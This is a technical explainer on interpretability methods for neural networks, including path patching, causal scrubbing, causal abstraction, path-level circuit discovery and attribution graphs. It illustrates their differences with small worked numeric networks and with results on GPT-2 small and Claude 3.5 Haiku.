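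The initial claim about keys is stricter than the one in the path patching study. Under this claim, only the previous token matters to head 0.0, and the head's attention pattern need not come from the reference text. The researchers described the experiment to some people who had written about induction heads and asked them to guess the result. The guesses were roughly right, so specialists apparently did not expect the simple explanation to capture most of the effect.

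The first two refinements resemble those in the path patching study, except that the layer 0 attention patterns come from the partner text. This causes a problem for heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. For example, at the last "Democratic" in one passage, head 0.2 attends to all occurrences of the word. In layer 0, every copy of a token has the same embedding, so the head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current one. An attention pattern taken from the partner text, where the copies are in different places, does not reproduce that output.

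For hypothesis 3, the researchers ran these three heads and head 0.0 unchanged when computing queries and keys, and the score rose to 91%. But this hypothesis is much less specific about what the heads do. To make it more specific, the researchers split each self-attending head's output into a prediction and an error, as in the parenthesis study. The prediction is what the head would output if it attended only to the current token. For the queries, they took the prediction from the reference text and the error from the partner text. They treated the keys as in hypothesis 2. The score fell to 86%, which they accepted in exchange for a more specific hypothesis.

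### Whether the percentages match

The two studies measured different things, so 28% is not directly comparable with 35%, nor 73.5% with 86%, even though the models fit the same description and the heads have the same numbers.

| | Path patching study | Causal scrubbing study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two attention layers, eight heads each | Same description and head numbers |
| Text | OpenWebText, 300 tokens at a time | Same |
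| Predictions scored | All | Only those after selected tokens |
| Measure | Average absolute change in loss | Change in average loss |
| Meaning of 0% | Induction heads run on another text | Same |
| Loss difference at 0% | 0.702 | 0.053 |

The scrubbing researchers selected tokens by comparing two simple predictors. One uses only how often B follows A in general, and the other also counts how often B has followed A earlier in the same text. They put A on the list if the second predictor does noticeably better after A on average. They report that scoring every prediction, instead of only those after listed tokens, lowers the recovered percentages.

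The measures also differ in how they count improvements in loss. In the Batiste article, "Newport Folk" appears before "Newport Jazz". At the second "Newport", the intact model predicts "Folk" by induction, so the patched model, which is worse at induction, has a lower loss on "Jazz". The path patching study counts this as a further error, whereas in the scrubbing study it offsets an increase in loss elsewhere. The first section gave an extreme case of such offsetting, in which mean ablation left the average output unchanged although the individual outputs changed by 26 on average.

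Redwood Research prefers average loss because some of a model's behaviour may be noise. A randomly initialised model does nothing interesting, but matching its full range of outputs would require explaining the source of all its noise. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give another case where averaging is useful, in which one set of prompts is about which of two animals is bigger and a matching set is about which is smaller. A tendency to name common animals helps on one set and hurts on the other, so averaging over both sets cancels its effect and leaves the effect of the parts that store facts about animals. For most purposes, though, they recommend measures that don't let effects cancel across examples. A commenter on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* noted that opposite effects could still cancel within a single example, but thought this less likely in practice.

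The long hypothesis on the induction subset is most comparable to hypothesis 2 in the scrubbing study. Both use a three-token window and explain about 76%, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that their induction subset is the same as the earlier one. But the raw figures cannot be on the same scale. Loss is never negative, so if it averages 0.160 before an intervention and 0.213 after, the average absolute change cannot exceed the sum, 0.373. The path patching study reports a baseline of 0.907 on this subset. The two studies must have averaged the loss differently or scored different predictions, so the agreement at 76% may be a coincidence.

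The qualitative findings are easier to compare. In both studies, the standard explanation missed most of the effect, and scores improved when the layer 0 heads could pass on transformed copies of tokens and when queries and keys could use three tokens. Only the path patching study reported parroting, perhaps because it scored all predictions, while the scrubbing study concentrated on tokens where induction was likely to help.

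### What a set of paths leaves out

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing allows two inputs to be swapped at a node if the interpretation gives them the same value there. If each node in the interpretation graph passes on everything it receives, no two different inputs are interchangeable, so every important path keeps the reference input. The unimportant paths can take any input, and path patching uses a single one for all of them. Each run therefore needs only two inputs, compared with up to 51 for the parenthesis checker.

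The saving is possible because the hypothesis doesn't specify what the nodes compute. The first path hypothesis would have scored 28.2% under any label for head 0.0, since it allowed the head to use any token up to j. A path set can still express part of a role if the graph has a separate node for each position. For example, excluding the tokens before j − 1 limits where the key's information can come from, though it doesn't specify what the model does with that information.

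The hypotheses in the scrubbing table are also of this kind. Their interpretation graphs are copies of the network's graph with the unimportant edges removed, and every node computes the identity. These hypotheses are more detailed than those in the path patching study, mainly because the researchers split the heads into smaller parts.

A fifth hypothesis adds a claim that a set of paths cannot express. Head 0.0 does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the apostrophe is two tokens, it attends from "ve" back to "I". The researchers wrote a short rule that classifies a position as atypical if the previous token is "a", "an" or part of certain quotation marks, or if the current token is "to" or a full stop. They took the head's attention at each position only from texts where that position had the same classification. The score for keys rose from 91% to 94%, and the total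 from 86% to 89%.

With a set of paths, the attention pattern must come from either the reference text, which preserves everything about it, or an unrelated text, which preserves almost nothing. The rule instead preserves one yes-or-no distinction. The researchers knew the rule was too crude, because it treats positions after "a" and positions at "to" as interchangeable even though the head attends to different places in the two cases.

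## Small worked graphs: what nodes, edges, paths and trees can each express

A list of edges can sometimes express a hypothesis as precisely as a set of paths. This is the case in the two-block network from the first section, drawn without the node A, because each of the four paths has an edge that no other path uses. With three blocks, some paths have no such edge, so a list of edges is not always enough.

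### Three blocks, eight paths

The blocks are f₀, f₁ and f₂. Each one reads the sum of the input and all earlier blocks' outputs, and the network's output is the sum of the input and all three blocks' outputs. The graph has ten edges and eight paths, each named by the blocks it passes through. For example, path 0-1 is x → f₀ → f₁ → output.

Suppose a researcher claims that paths 0-1 and 1-2 matter but path 0-1-2 does not. A list of nodes can't express this, because each of the three blocks lies on a path that matters, and a list that includes all three keeps all eight paths. A list of edges can't express it either. Path 0-1 needs x → f₀, f₀ → f₁ and f₁ → output, and path 1-2 needs x → f₁, f₁ → f₂ and f₂ → output. These six edges also complete path 0-1-2 and path 1, which passes through only f₁. Adding edges never removes a path, so every list that keeps 0-1 and 1-2 also keeps 0-1-2.

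Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that sets of paths are strictly more expressive than sets of nodes. This graph has 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of paths, of which lists of nodes can pick out 8 and lists of edges 160. In the two-block network, lists of edges can pick out all 16 sets of paths.

We can easily build a network for which the researcher's claim is true. Let f₀ multiply its input by 10, f₁ copy its input, and f₂ return the last digit of its input. On the reference input 1, the blocks output 10, 11 and 2, and the network outputs 1 + 10 + 11 + 2 = 24. On the counterfactual input 2, it outputs 48.

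| Part that carries the counterfactual input | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Path 0-1 | 34 |
| Path 1-2 | 25 |
| Path 0-1-2 | 24 |
| Edge x → f₀ | 44 |
| Edge f₀ → f₁ | 34 |
| Edge f₁ → f₂ | 25 |
| Edge f₂ → output | 26 |

Path 0-1-2 has no effect because f₀ only changes the tens and f₂ doesn't depend on them. But all four edges on that path have an effect, since each also belongs to another path that has an effect.

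### One node, two values

*How To Do Patching Fast*, a post that introduces a software library for editing edges, shows how to change a single path without unrolling the network. The method runs the network on the counterfactual input and overwrites every edge not on the path with its value on the reference input, which reverses the usual roles of the two inputs. For path 0-1-2, f₀ outputs 20, f₁ reads 1 + 20 and outputs 21, and f₂ reads 1 + 10 + 21 = 32 and outputs 2. The final sum uses the stored value 11 for f₁ instead of its new output, so the result is 24, as in the table.

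The trick doesn't work for the stronger hypothesis that paths 0-1 and 1-2 are the only ones that matter. To test it, path patching gives the counterfactual input to the other six paths. The final sum then needs the value that f₁ computes from x = 2 and f₀ = 10, which is 12. Meanwhile, f₂ needs the value that f₁ computes from x = 1 and f₀ = 20, which is 21. Ordinary runs on the two inputs give 11 and 22, so neither value is available from storage, and one pass through the network computes only one new value for f₁. The unrolled network has a separate copy of f₁ for each. (The test returns 37 instead of 24, so this stronger hypothesis is false here.)

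The post's example has the same structure. One path runs from an early attention head through an MLP to a later head, and another runs between two different heads through the same MLP. The MLP has to process two different inputs, and both results have to reach the output. Editing edges is enough only if each node needs at most one value beyond its values in the two ordinary runs.

We can also pick out exactly paths 0-1 and 1-2 without fully unrolling the graph. If we rewrite the graph with two copies of f₁, one that feeds the output and one that feeds f₂, a list of six edges is enough. Causal scrubbing allows this kind of rewrite. But the researcher has to know which node to copy, whereas full unrolling copies every shared node.

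### The recanting witness

This problem had already come up in causal inference. In 2001, Judea Pearl defined path-specific effects, which measure how one variable affects another only along chosen routes. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments can determine such an effect. In their definition, the researcher chooses a set of edges. Each variable responds normally to its causes along those edges, and along all others it receives the values its causes would have had if the treatment had stayed at its reference level. This is the same as the reversed run described above. Despite the name, the definition selects edges, so it can't express the claim that only paths 0-1 and 1-2 matter.

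Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Every variable except the headaches directly affects survival. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as though they had never received AZT. The researcher then has to give pneumonia two values. Its direct effect on survival depends on whether the patient gets pneumonia with AZT, but the antibiotics depend on whether the patient would have had it without AZT.

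No experiment can observe both values in one patient. If half of all patients get pneumonia with AZT and half get it without AZT, a trial can't show whether they are the same people, and the answer depends on whether they are. The corresponding question about painkillers can be answered, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so the question involves only one value for headaches.

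Avin and colleagues turned this into a general condition. Experiments can't determine the effect if some variable W satisfies all of the following, and in models without hidden common causes these are the only cases where they fail:

- An unblocked path leads from the treatment to W.
- An unblocked path leads from W to the outcome.
- A blocked path also leads from W to the outcome.

Causal inference researchers call W a recanting witness, because its value on one route contradicts its value on another. The recanting witness is pneumonia in the AZT example and f₁ in the three-block network. But researchers can run a neural network any number of times from the same state and copy any activation, so they can get both values. The only difficulties for networks are how to write the claim and how much computation the test takes.

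### Mixing three inputs

Unrolling also changes which combinations of inputs a test can produce. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows this with a four-node graph. A is the input, B reads A, C reads A and B, and D reads B and C. The paths from A to D are A-B-D, A-C-D and A-B-C-D.

We can use digits to show how a node's output mixes contributions from several paths. Let B copy A, let C compute 10 × A + B, and let D compute 100 × B + C. When A is 1, D outputs 111. The first digit comes through A-B-D, the middle one through A-C-D, and the last one through A-B-C-D.

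If we run the network on 1 but use an interchange intervention to set B to its value on 2, the output is 212. If we also set C to its value on 3, the output is 233, which no longer contains the original input. At least two of the three digits always match. If C runs normally, it receives the same B as D does, so the first and last digits agree. If we replace C with its value on another input, the last two digits agree.

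In the unrolled graph, C has its own copy of B, so we can give 2 to the B that feeds D, 3 to the A that feeds C, and 4 to the B that feeds C. The output is then 234, which mixes three inputs.

### Causal abstraction and two weaker tests

The same post compares causal scrubbing with other ways to test an interpretation graph. They differ in which interventions they make and where they look for the effects. The most demanding is causal abstraction. Let L be the network, H the interpretation graph and τ a translation from the values in L to those in H. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that τ can translate,

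τ(L after i) = H after τ(i).

Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and running H with it. The values must agree at every node of H, not just at the output.

Geiger and colleagues let one variable in H correspond to a group of variables in L. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of why this is useful. One neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. The two neurons have equal values exactly when x₁ and x₂ are equal, but neither neuron's value alone is enough to determine whether they are. The variable "x₁ equals x₂" therefore corresponds to the pair. Causal scrubbing matches single nodes, so a researcher would first have to merge the two neurons into one node in the network's graph.

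In practice, nobody writes out a translation for every activation, so researchers measure interchange intervention accuracy, which doesn't need one. They choose some nodes, a base input and one source input for each node. They then run both the network and H on the base input, with each chosen node set to the value it takes on its source input, and compare the two outputs. The accuracy is the share of random trials in which the outputs match. Because the test doesn't compare intermediate values, 100% accuracy does not guarantee that H is a causal abstraction.

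Locally consistent abstraction, which Erik Jenner had proposed earlier, uses explicit translations but checks only one step at a time. If a node X in H computes f_X and its counterpart in the network computes g_X, the condition is

f_X(τ(inputs to X)) = τ(g_X(inputs to X)).

Researchers can learn τ from data, and they accept H if any suitable translation exists. τ must leave the output unchanged, since otherwise it could translate every output to the same constant.

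Every causal abstraction passes both of these weaker tests. Jenner and colleagues think there are probably no other implications among the four methods, but they had not written down a counterexample for every pair. The results for their main examples follow.

| Explanation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange accuracy | Local consistency | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every node matters and stores everything it receives | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
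| Includes invented parts that never affect the output | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Mentions only one of two identical copies | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts | Rejects |

The explanation in the top row passes causal scrubbing because it leaves nothing to replace. Its last node only holds everything that came before, so it never produces an answer of its own. It fails the other methods because they compare its output with the network's.

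As an example of an invented part, suppose a network computes the parity of its input and then multiplies it by zero. An interpretation graph could label the parity node "is the input greater than 5?" and ignore it at the output. Tests that compare only outputs can't detect the mistake. The two methods that use translations can, because no translation turns parity into the answer to that question. Jenner and colleagues suggest that preferring simpler explanations might remove such parts, but they don't know whether it would fully solve the problem.

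Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both copies of the input, the network outputs their average, and H mentions only B₁. On the base input 1, setting B₁ to its value on input 3 makes the network output 2, but H predicts 3. The local test misses this if it takes B₁ and B₂ from the same input, because their average then always equals B₁.

The local test also does not measure how errors accumulate across steps. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers, and H runs the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. Each step of H is almost exactly right, so the local errors are small. But the system is chaotic, so after enough steps the two simulations end in completely different places, and H scores badly on both causal scrubbing and interchange accuracy.

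### Five voters and the inputs 1, 7 and 18

Early versions of the interchange test changed only one node at a time. Jenner and colleagues constructed a false explanation that such a test can never reject. The network has five nodes, each of which computes whether the input is between 5 and 10. The output is the majority vote. The explanation gives the nodes three different jobs:

- Two nodes compute whether the input is at least 5.
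- Two nodes compute whether it is at most 10.
- One node computes whether it is between 5 and 10.

The explanation's output is true if at least four of the five conditions are true. Changing one vote never changes the network's output, because the other four votes still match. It doesn't change the explanation's output either. If the input is in the range, all five conditions are true, and losing one leaves four. If the input is out of range, exactly two are true, and gaining one makes only three. The network and the explanation therefore give the same output in every trial.

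Changing two nodes together exposes the error. We run the explanation and the network on the input 1, but set the two "at least 5" nodes to their values on 7. The explanation then has four true conditions and outputs true, while the network has two votes out of five and outputs false.

Causal scrubbing replaces the activations of all five nodes in each run. Let the dataset be {1, 7, 18}, with each input equally likely. A node can take its activation from any input on which the explanation assigns it the same value.

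| Reference input | Inputs for the "at least 5" nodes | Inputs for the "at most 10" nodes | Inputs for the "between" node | Chance that the network outputs true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 or 7 | 1 or 18 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 or 18 | 1 or 7 | 7 | 11/16 |
| 18 | 7 or 18 | 18 | 1 or 18 | 0 |

For the reference input 7, the "between" node always outputs true, and each of the other four nodes outputs true half the time. A majority therefore requires at least two of those four to be true, which happens in 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 of the 16 equally likely cases. The scrubbed average is 1/3 × 11/16 = 11/48, or about 0.23, compared with 1/3 for the intact network.

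This result depends on changing several nodes together, which later versions of the interchange test also do. Unrolling doesn't affect the result, because none of the five nodes feeds into another.

### Stricter, or only more expressive?

Jenner and colleagues call unrolling the only way causal scrubbing is stricter than all the other methods. One commenter on the post disagreed, saying that unrolling mainly lets researchers express the hypothesis they have in mind. For example, researchers can state that a head in one layer matters only to a particular head in the next layer.

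The small graphs support both views. In the three-block network, the claim about paths 0-1 and 1-2 has no equivalent in the original graph, so unrolling makes the language richer. Unrolling can also make a test stricter. If D in the four-node graph is changed to output 1 when all three digits differ and 0 otherwise, it outputs 0 on every actual input, because the digits are the same. An interpretation graph could have the same four nodes and edges but only one possible value for each node. This explanation passes under interchange interventions on the original graph, because they always leave two digits equal and the output stays 0. Causal scrubbing draws the three digits separately. If the dataset is {1, 2, 3}, they all differ in 6 of the 27 equally likely combinations, and the average output rises from 0 to 0.22.

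It isn't obvious that the explanation should fail, because the network's output is constant on every input it receives. Jenner was unsure what it means for a mechanism to be important if the goal is only to explain behaviour on actual inputs. He also noted that stricter tests make acceptable explanations larger or harder to find, and that nobody knows how much this helps explanations hold up on new kinds of input.

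The commenter regarded unrolling as just another way to rewrite the network's graph. Another participant mostly agreed, but repeated the earlier worry that unrestricted rewriting can produce a hypothesis that no longer corresponds to the original computation. This objection applies less to unrolling than to most rewrites, because each copy computes the same function as the original node.

Geiger and colleagues obtain the same mixtures without drawing a tree. They define a recursive interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would take under another interchange intervention. Each nested run replaces one branch of the tree. In the original four-node graph, we can run the network on 3 with B set to its value on 4, which makes C equal 34. If we then set C to 34 and B to its value on 2, D outputs 234. Geiger and colleagues treat both path patching and causal scrubbing this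 way.

This also weakens the claim that causal scrubbing is stricter than everything else. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the version of causal abstraction with grouped variables always covers recursive interchange interventions, so an explanation that meets this standard must also make the right prediction for mixtures like 234.

### The number of paths in GPT-2 small

In GPT-2 small, a path can skip a layer's attention heads or go through one of the 12, which makes 13 options. It can then go through the MLP or skip it, so each layer offers 26 options and the 12 layers together have 26¹² paths, or about 10¹⁷. This count ignores token positions and treats each head's query, key and value inputs as one. Counting those inputs separately gives 37 × 2 = 74 options per layer and about 3 × 10²² paths in total.

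The number of edges is far smaller. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) counts 10,296 edges among the model's 156 heads and MLPs. This is fewer than the 11,611 given earlier because its formula covers only edges into heads in later layers. The paper also divides each edge into 64 directions, but that still gives only 658,944 parts.

Nobody can build the full tree for such a model, but most tests don't need it. Path patching, for instance, reduces computation by giving all the unimportant paths the same input. The amount of computation depends on how many different values each node has to take. Interchange interventions on the original graph and local consistency checks take time proportional to the size of the graph, though there are exponentially many interventions to choose from. Local checks also require learning the translations, which can be impossible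 in practice. Suppose that a node stores its input according to H, but the network node scrambles that input with a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. A correct translation exists, but finding it would require reversing that function.

Testing one path also takes little compute. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) follows a change along a path and runs only the nodes on it. In the three-block network, switching the input of path 0-1-2 from 1 to 2 raises the outputs of f₀ and then f₁ by 10 each, but f₂'s output stays at 2, so the path's effect is zero. To find important paths, *IPE* starts at the output and works backwards, extending a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. The search assumes that a longer path never contributes more than the part already tested.

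On the indirect object task, the search recovered 97.5% of the nodes and 47.6% of the edges that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small. Brunello and colleagues also entered the method in a public benchmark that measures the distance between a circuit's performance and the model's, where 0 is best. With counterfactual inputs, it scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small, equal to the best score they list. On Qwen2.5, which has more layers, it scored 0.57, compared with 0.01 for the best method. They suspect the search found too few edges in Qwen2.5.

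The benchmark accepts only edge scores, so Brunello and colleagues scored each edge by summing the scores of all the paths that use it. This discards the information that only paths can express. In the three-block network, f₀ → f₁ would get a high score from path 0-1 and f₁ → f₂ from path 1-2, so a circuit made of the highest-scoring edges would again include path 0-1-2, even though that path's score is zero.

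## Skill paths and attribution graphs: ranking the paths that matter

Causal scrubbing and path patching both start with a claim about which parts of a network matter. Other methods first score how much each path or connection contributes to an output and rank them by score. The researcher then interprets the highest-ranked ones.

A contribution score divides one output among the parts that produced it, while an ablation test predicts what will stay unchanged across many inputs when certain parts receive other values.

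A small network shows how much the answers can differ. Node a multiplies the input by 100, node b multiplies it by −100, and the output is the sum of the input and both results, so the network always returns its input. On the reference input 1, the direct path contributes 1, the path through a contributes 100, and the path through b contributes −100. The counterfactual input is 2.

| Paths that carry the counterfactual input | Output |
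|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Through a | 101 |
| Through b | −99 |
| Through a and through b | 1 |
| Direct | 2 |
| All three | 2 |

The paths through a and b rank highest by size of contribution, and the direct path's contribution is negligible. But the paths through a and b cancel on every input, so giving both of them the same counterfactual input changes nothing. In the ablation test, the hypothesis that only the direct path matters therefore explains 100% of the effect. Both results are correct, because the output depends heavily on a and b staying in balance even though together they pass on no information about the input.

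Path contributions also may not be additive, as in the two-layer network from the first section, where f₁ squares the sum of the values from two paths. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle such interactions.

### Following a change along one path

Brunello and colleagues leave the interactions alone and measure each path separately. Take a path that runs through nodes a, b and c. Write xₐ, x_b and x_c for what these nodes receive in an ordinary run, and xₐ′ for what a receives on the counterfactual input. Then

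Δₐ = fₐ(xₐ′) − fₐ(xₐ)

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δₐ) − f_b(x_b)

Δ_c = f_c(x_c + Δ_b) − f_c(x_c).

Each node runs on its ordinary input plus the change from the previous node, and passes on only the resulting change in its output. To remove the path altogether, the calculation starts from Δₐ = −fₐ(xₐ). The method adds the last change to the final residual stream, and the path's contribution is the effect of this addition on the model's prediction.

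In the two-layer network, changing the input from 1 to 3 along the path through both layers raises f₀'s output by 4. f₁ then receives 7 instead of 3, so its output rises by 49 − 9 = 40. The unrolled network gave the same 40 when only x₃ changed. Removing the path instead changes the output by 1 − 9 = −8.

With counterfactual inputs, the score combines two relative changes. Let t be the original answer and t′ the answer to the counterfactual prompt, with probabilities P before the change and P* after it:

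score = ½ [(P*(t′) − P(t′)) / P(t′) + (P(t) − P*(t)) / P*(t)].

If t falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and t′ rises from 0.10 to 0.12, both terms are 0.2 and so is the score.

The search works backwards because a partial path that already reaches the output has its own effect. A partial path that starts at the input could continue in many directions, and measuring its effect would take a full run of the model. Brunello and colleagues tried to estimate that effect with gradients, but the estimates were poor in the early layers, where choices matter most in a forward search.

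However, working backwards can hide a cancellation. Suppose the small network had an extra node that summed the outputs of a and b. That node would always output 0, so the partial path from it to the output would have no effect, and the search would stop there without reaching a or b. When a and b connect directly to the output instead, the paths through them rank highest.

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, circuits found by removing paths matched the model's performance less closely than circuits found by substitution with counterfactual inputs. The gaps on the benchmark mentioned earlier were 0.28 and 0.02, respectively. Brunello and colleagues expected this because the benchmark itself uses counterfactual inputs. The two versions also found somewhat different nodes, and only their union included every node in the published circuit, not counting the negative name movers.

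### Skill paths

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, turn the interactions into separate terms. In GPT-2 small, an MLP reads the sum of the layer's input X and the attention output, which they rewrite as

MLP(attn(X) + X) = MLP(attn(X)) + MLP(X) + Cps(X).

The compensation term Cps(X) is whatever makes the equation true. In the two-layer network, f₁ receives 2 + 1 and outputs 9. It would output 4 and 1 if it received the two numbers separately, so the compensation is 9 − (4 + 1) = 4.

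The preprint *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (2024) splits each layer into 29 terms: the unchanged input, the 12 heads, the MLP applied to the input, the MLP applied to each head's output, two compensation terms and a bias term. It calls the 25 terms that involve a head or the MLP "memory circuits", which the 2026 version renames "functional components". Each combines fixed weights, regarded as a memory learned in training, with a function that determines how much of that memory to read.

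Chen and colleagues call the decomposition linear and lossless because its 29 terms sum exactly to the layer's output. But the compensation terms are defined to make the sum exact, and most of the terms are still nonlinear functions of the input. The paths run only through the unchanged input and the 25 components, so an effect that needs two of these at once goes into a compensation term and is not part of any path.

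Pruning then takes two steps. The first shrinks the graph without changing the model's prediction. In the preprint, a greedy search sets one edge at a time to zero and removes it if the most likely next token stays the same. The 2026 version uses ACDC with activations from altered texts, and produces one graph for every ten texts.

Next comes causal mediation, which separates the skill from everything else that affects the prediction. For every text, the researchers write a background version, in which the model has no opportunity to use the skill, and a "self" version, which isolates what the last token alone predicts (such as "Bacon" after "Francis"). They prune the graph for all three. The score of a path is

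skill effect = (texts whose original graph has the path, but whose background and self graphs do not) / (all texts).

They keep paths that score above a threshold, and found that a threshold of 0.6 to 0.7 gave the best trade-off. Unlike the other contribution scores in this section, this score uses many inputs. But it measures how often pruning kept a path, not how strongly the path affected the output.

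Chen and colleagues used more than 10,000 texts to study three skills in GPT-2 small: carrying information from the previous token, induction, and in-context learning, which they tested on four datasets. They checked the paths by removing them from the pruned graphs and counting how often the output stayed the same.

| Paths removed | Share of outputs unchanged, across six datasets |
|---|---|
| 50 random paths | 0.46–0.62 |
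| 500 random paths | 0.18–0.30 |
| One skill's paths (325 to 622) | 0.00–0.08 |

Skill paths matter more than random ones. However, removing any skill's paths also destroyed performance on the other skills' datasets, so the test does not show that the paths are specific to one skill. The 2024 and 2026 versions of the paper report identical results despite using different pruning methods, so it is unclear which method produced them. Chen and colleagues do not test whether the skill paths are sufficient. They do not expect the paths to reproduce the output, because the paths leave out the background and self effects.

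The paper concludes from the paths that simpler skills sit in earlier layers and that complex skills contain simpler ones. The evidence for the first conclusion is reasonable. Nodes that receive more than ten paths are mostly in layers 1 and 2 for the previous-token skill and mostly in layers 2 to 6 for induction, though both lists include nodes in the last layer.

The evidence for the second is weaker. Chen and colleagues report that 74% of the edges in the induction paths also occur in the previous-token paths, compared with 19% for ordinary ACDC circuits. But if induction contained the previous-token skill, the reverse share should be high: most previous-token edges should occur in the induction paths. Their results for the year-comparison task suggest that they don't. Of that task's edges, 68% occur in the previous-token paths but only 13% in the induction paths, so at least 55% occur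 in the previous-token paths and not in the induction paths. There would be no such edges if induction contained the whole previous-token skill.

### A model with readable parts

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with interactions by holding most of the nonlinear steps fixed. They begin with a replacement model, in which an auxiliary network called a cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the MLPs. It consists of features, which are units that are usually inactive and that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features' activations and the reconstructed MLP output are

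a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k.

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises reconstruction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token. When these features replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts.

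To explain a particular answer, the researchers build a local replacement model for that prompt. They reuse the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run, and add an error term to each MLP output to correct for what the features missed. All activations then match the original model's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

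These fixed values make the direct effects between features linear. With a fixed attention pattern, a head multiplies the vectors it reads by constant matrices and adds the results with constant weights. Normalisation divides by a constant. The MLPs are gone, and each feature that replaced them writes a fixed vector scaled by its activation. So between the point where feature s writes and the point where feature t reads, there are only additions and multiplications by constants. If a_s doubles, its direct effect on t doubles as well:

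A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t).

The weight w(s→t) adds up every route from s to t that runs through heads and the residual stream without passing through another feature. All the edges into t, including those from tokens and error terms, sum exactly to the value that is compared with t's threshold. These edges form an attribution graph, whose nodes are the tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a public library that computes all the edges into a node with one backward pass, for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

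The graph cannot explain the attention patterns, because it takes them as given. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this limitation with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raises the score of "Sally" as the next token. It doesn't show that the model attends to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, which is the main step in induction.

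### From edges to paths

Each edge measures a direct effect, but many features affect the output through other features. To rank features by their total influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide it by the sum of the absolute weights going into the same target. The strength of a path is the product of these normalized weights, and one node's influence on another is the sum of the strengths of all paths between them.

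For example, suppose the output receives 6 from feature P and −2 from feature Q, while Q receives 1 from P and 3 from a token. The edges into the output become 0.75 and 0.25, and those into Q become 0.25 and 0.75. P's influence on the output is 0.75 directly plus 0.25 × 0.25 through Q, or 0.8125 in total. If the matrix A holds all these normalised edges, A² covers the paths with two edges, A³ those with three, and so on. The influence matrix is therefore

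B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

which takes every path into account without listing any.

Pruning keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80% of the total influence on the output. It then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence, weighting each edge by the influence of its target. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, while a 95% threshold left 236.

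Because the signs have been removed, paths that cancel in the output do not cancel in the ranking. In the network with nodes a and b, each of the four edges on the cancelling paths scores 100/201, while the direct edge scores 1/201. The direct edge has only 0.25% of the total score, so the 98% rule would discard the one path that determines the output.

A path in the graph may also be shorter than the corresponding path in the model, because a cross-layer feature can combine several steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. This is easier to read, but if Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other across layers in the original model, the shorter path hides it.

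### Perturbing the original model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on the original model. They changed the activations of selected features, kept the attention patterns fixed, and checked whether later features and the output responded as predicted.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit of the sum and for its approximate size. Reversing the sign of the features for a first number ending in 6 suppressed the last-digit path and left the other mostly intact. The answer changed from 95 to 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. However, suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning would suggest.

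On 20 prompts, a feature's influence predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct edge to the output or its activation did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of ablation was 0.72. Another experiment applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The error grew considerably over later layers.

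Some of this agreement is almost automatic because, with attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same weights that define the edge. The perturbations therefore mainly test indirect effects. In the case studies, the researchers also changed whole groups of features at once, often by more than was needed to set them to zero, and usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

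These experiments show that the chosen features affect the answer to a given prompt, but not that everything else can vary without affecting it. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether the small subgraphs in their case studies were sufficient, because those subgraphs leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as one for "this is a math problem".

### What changed after 2025

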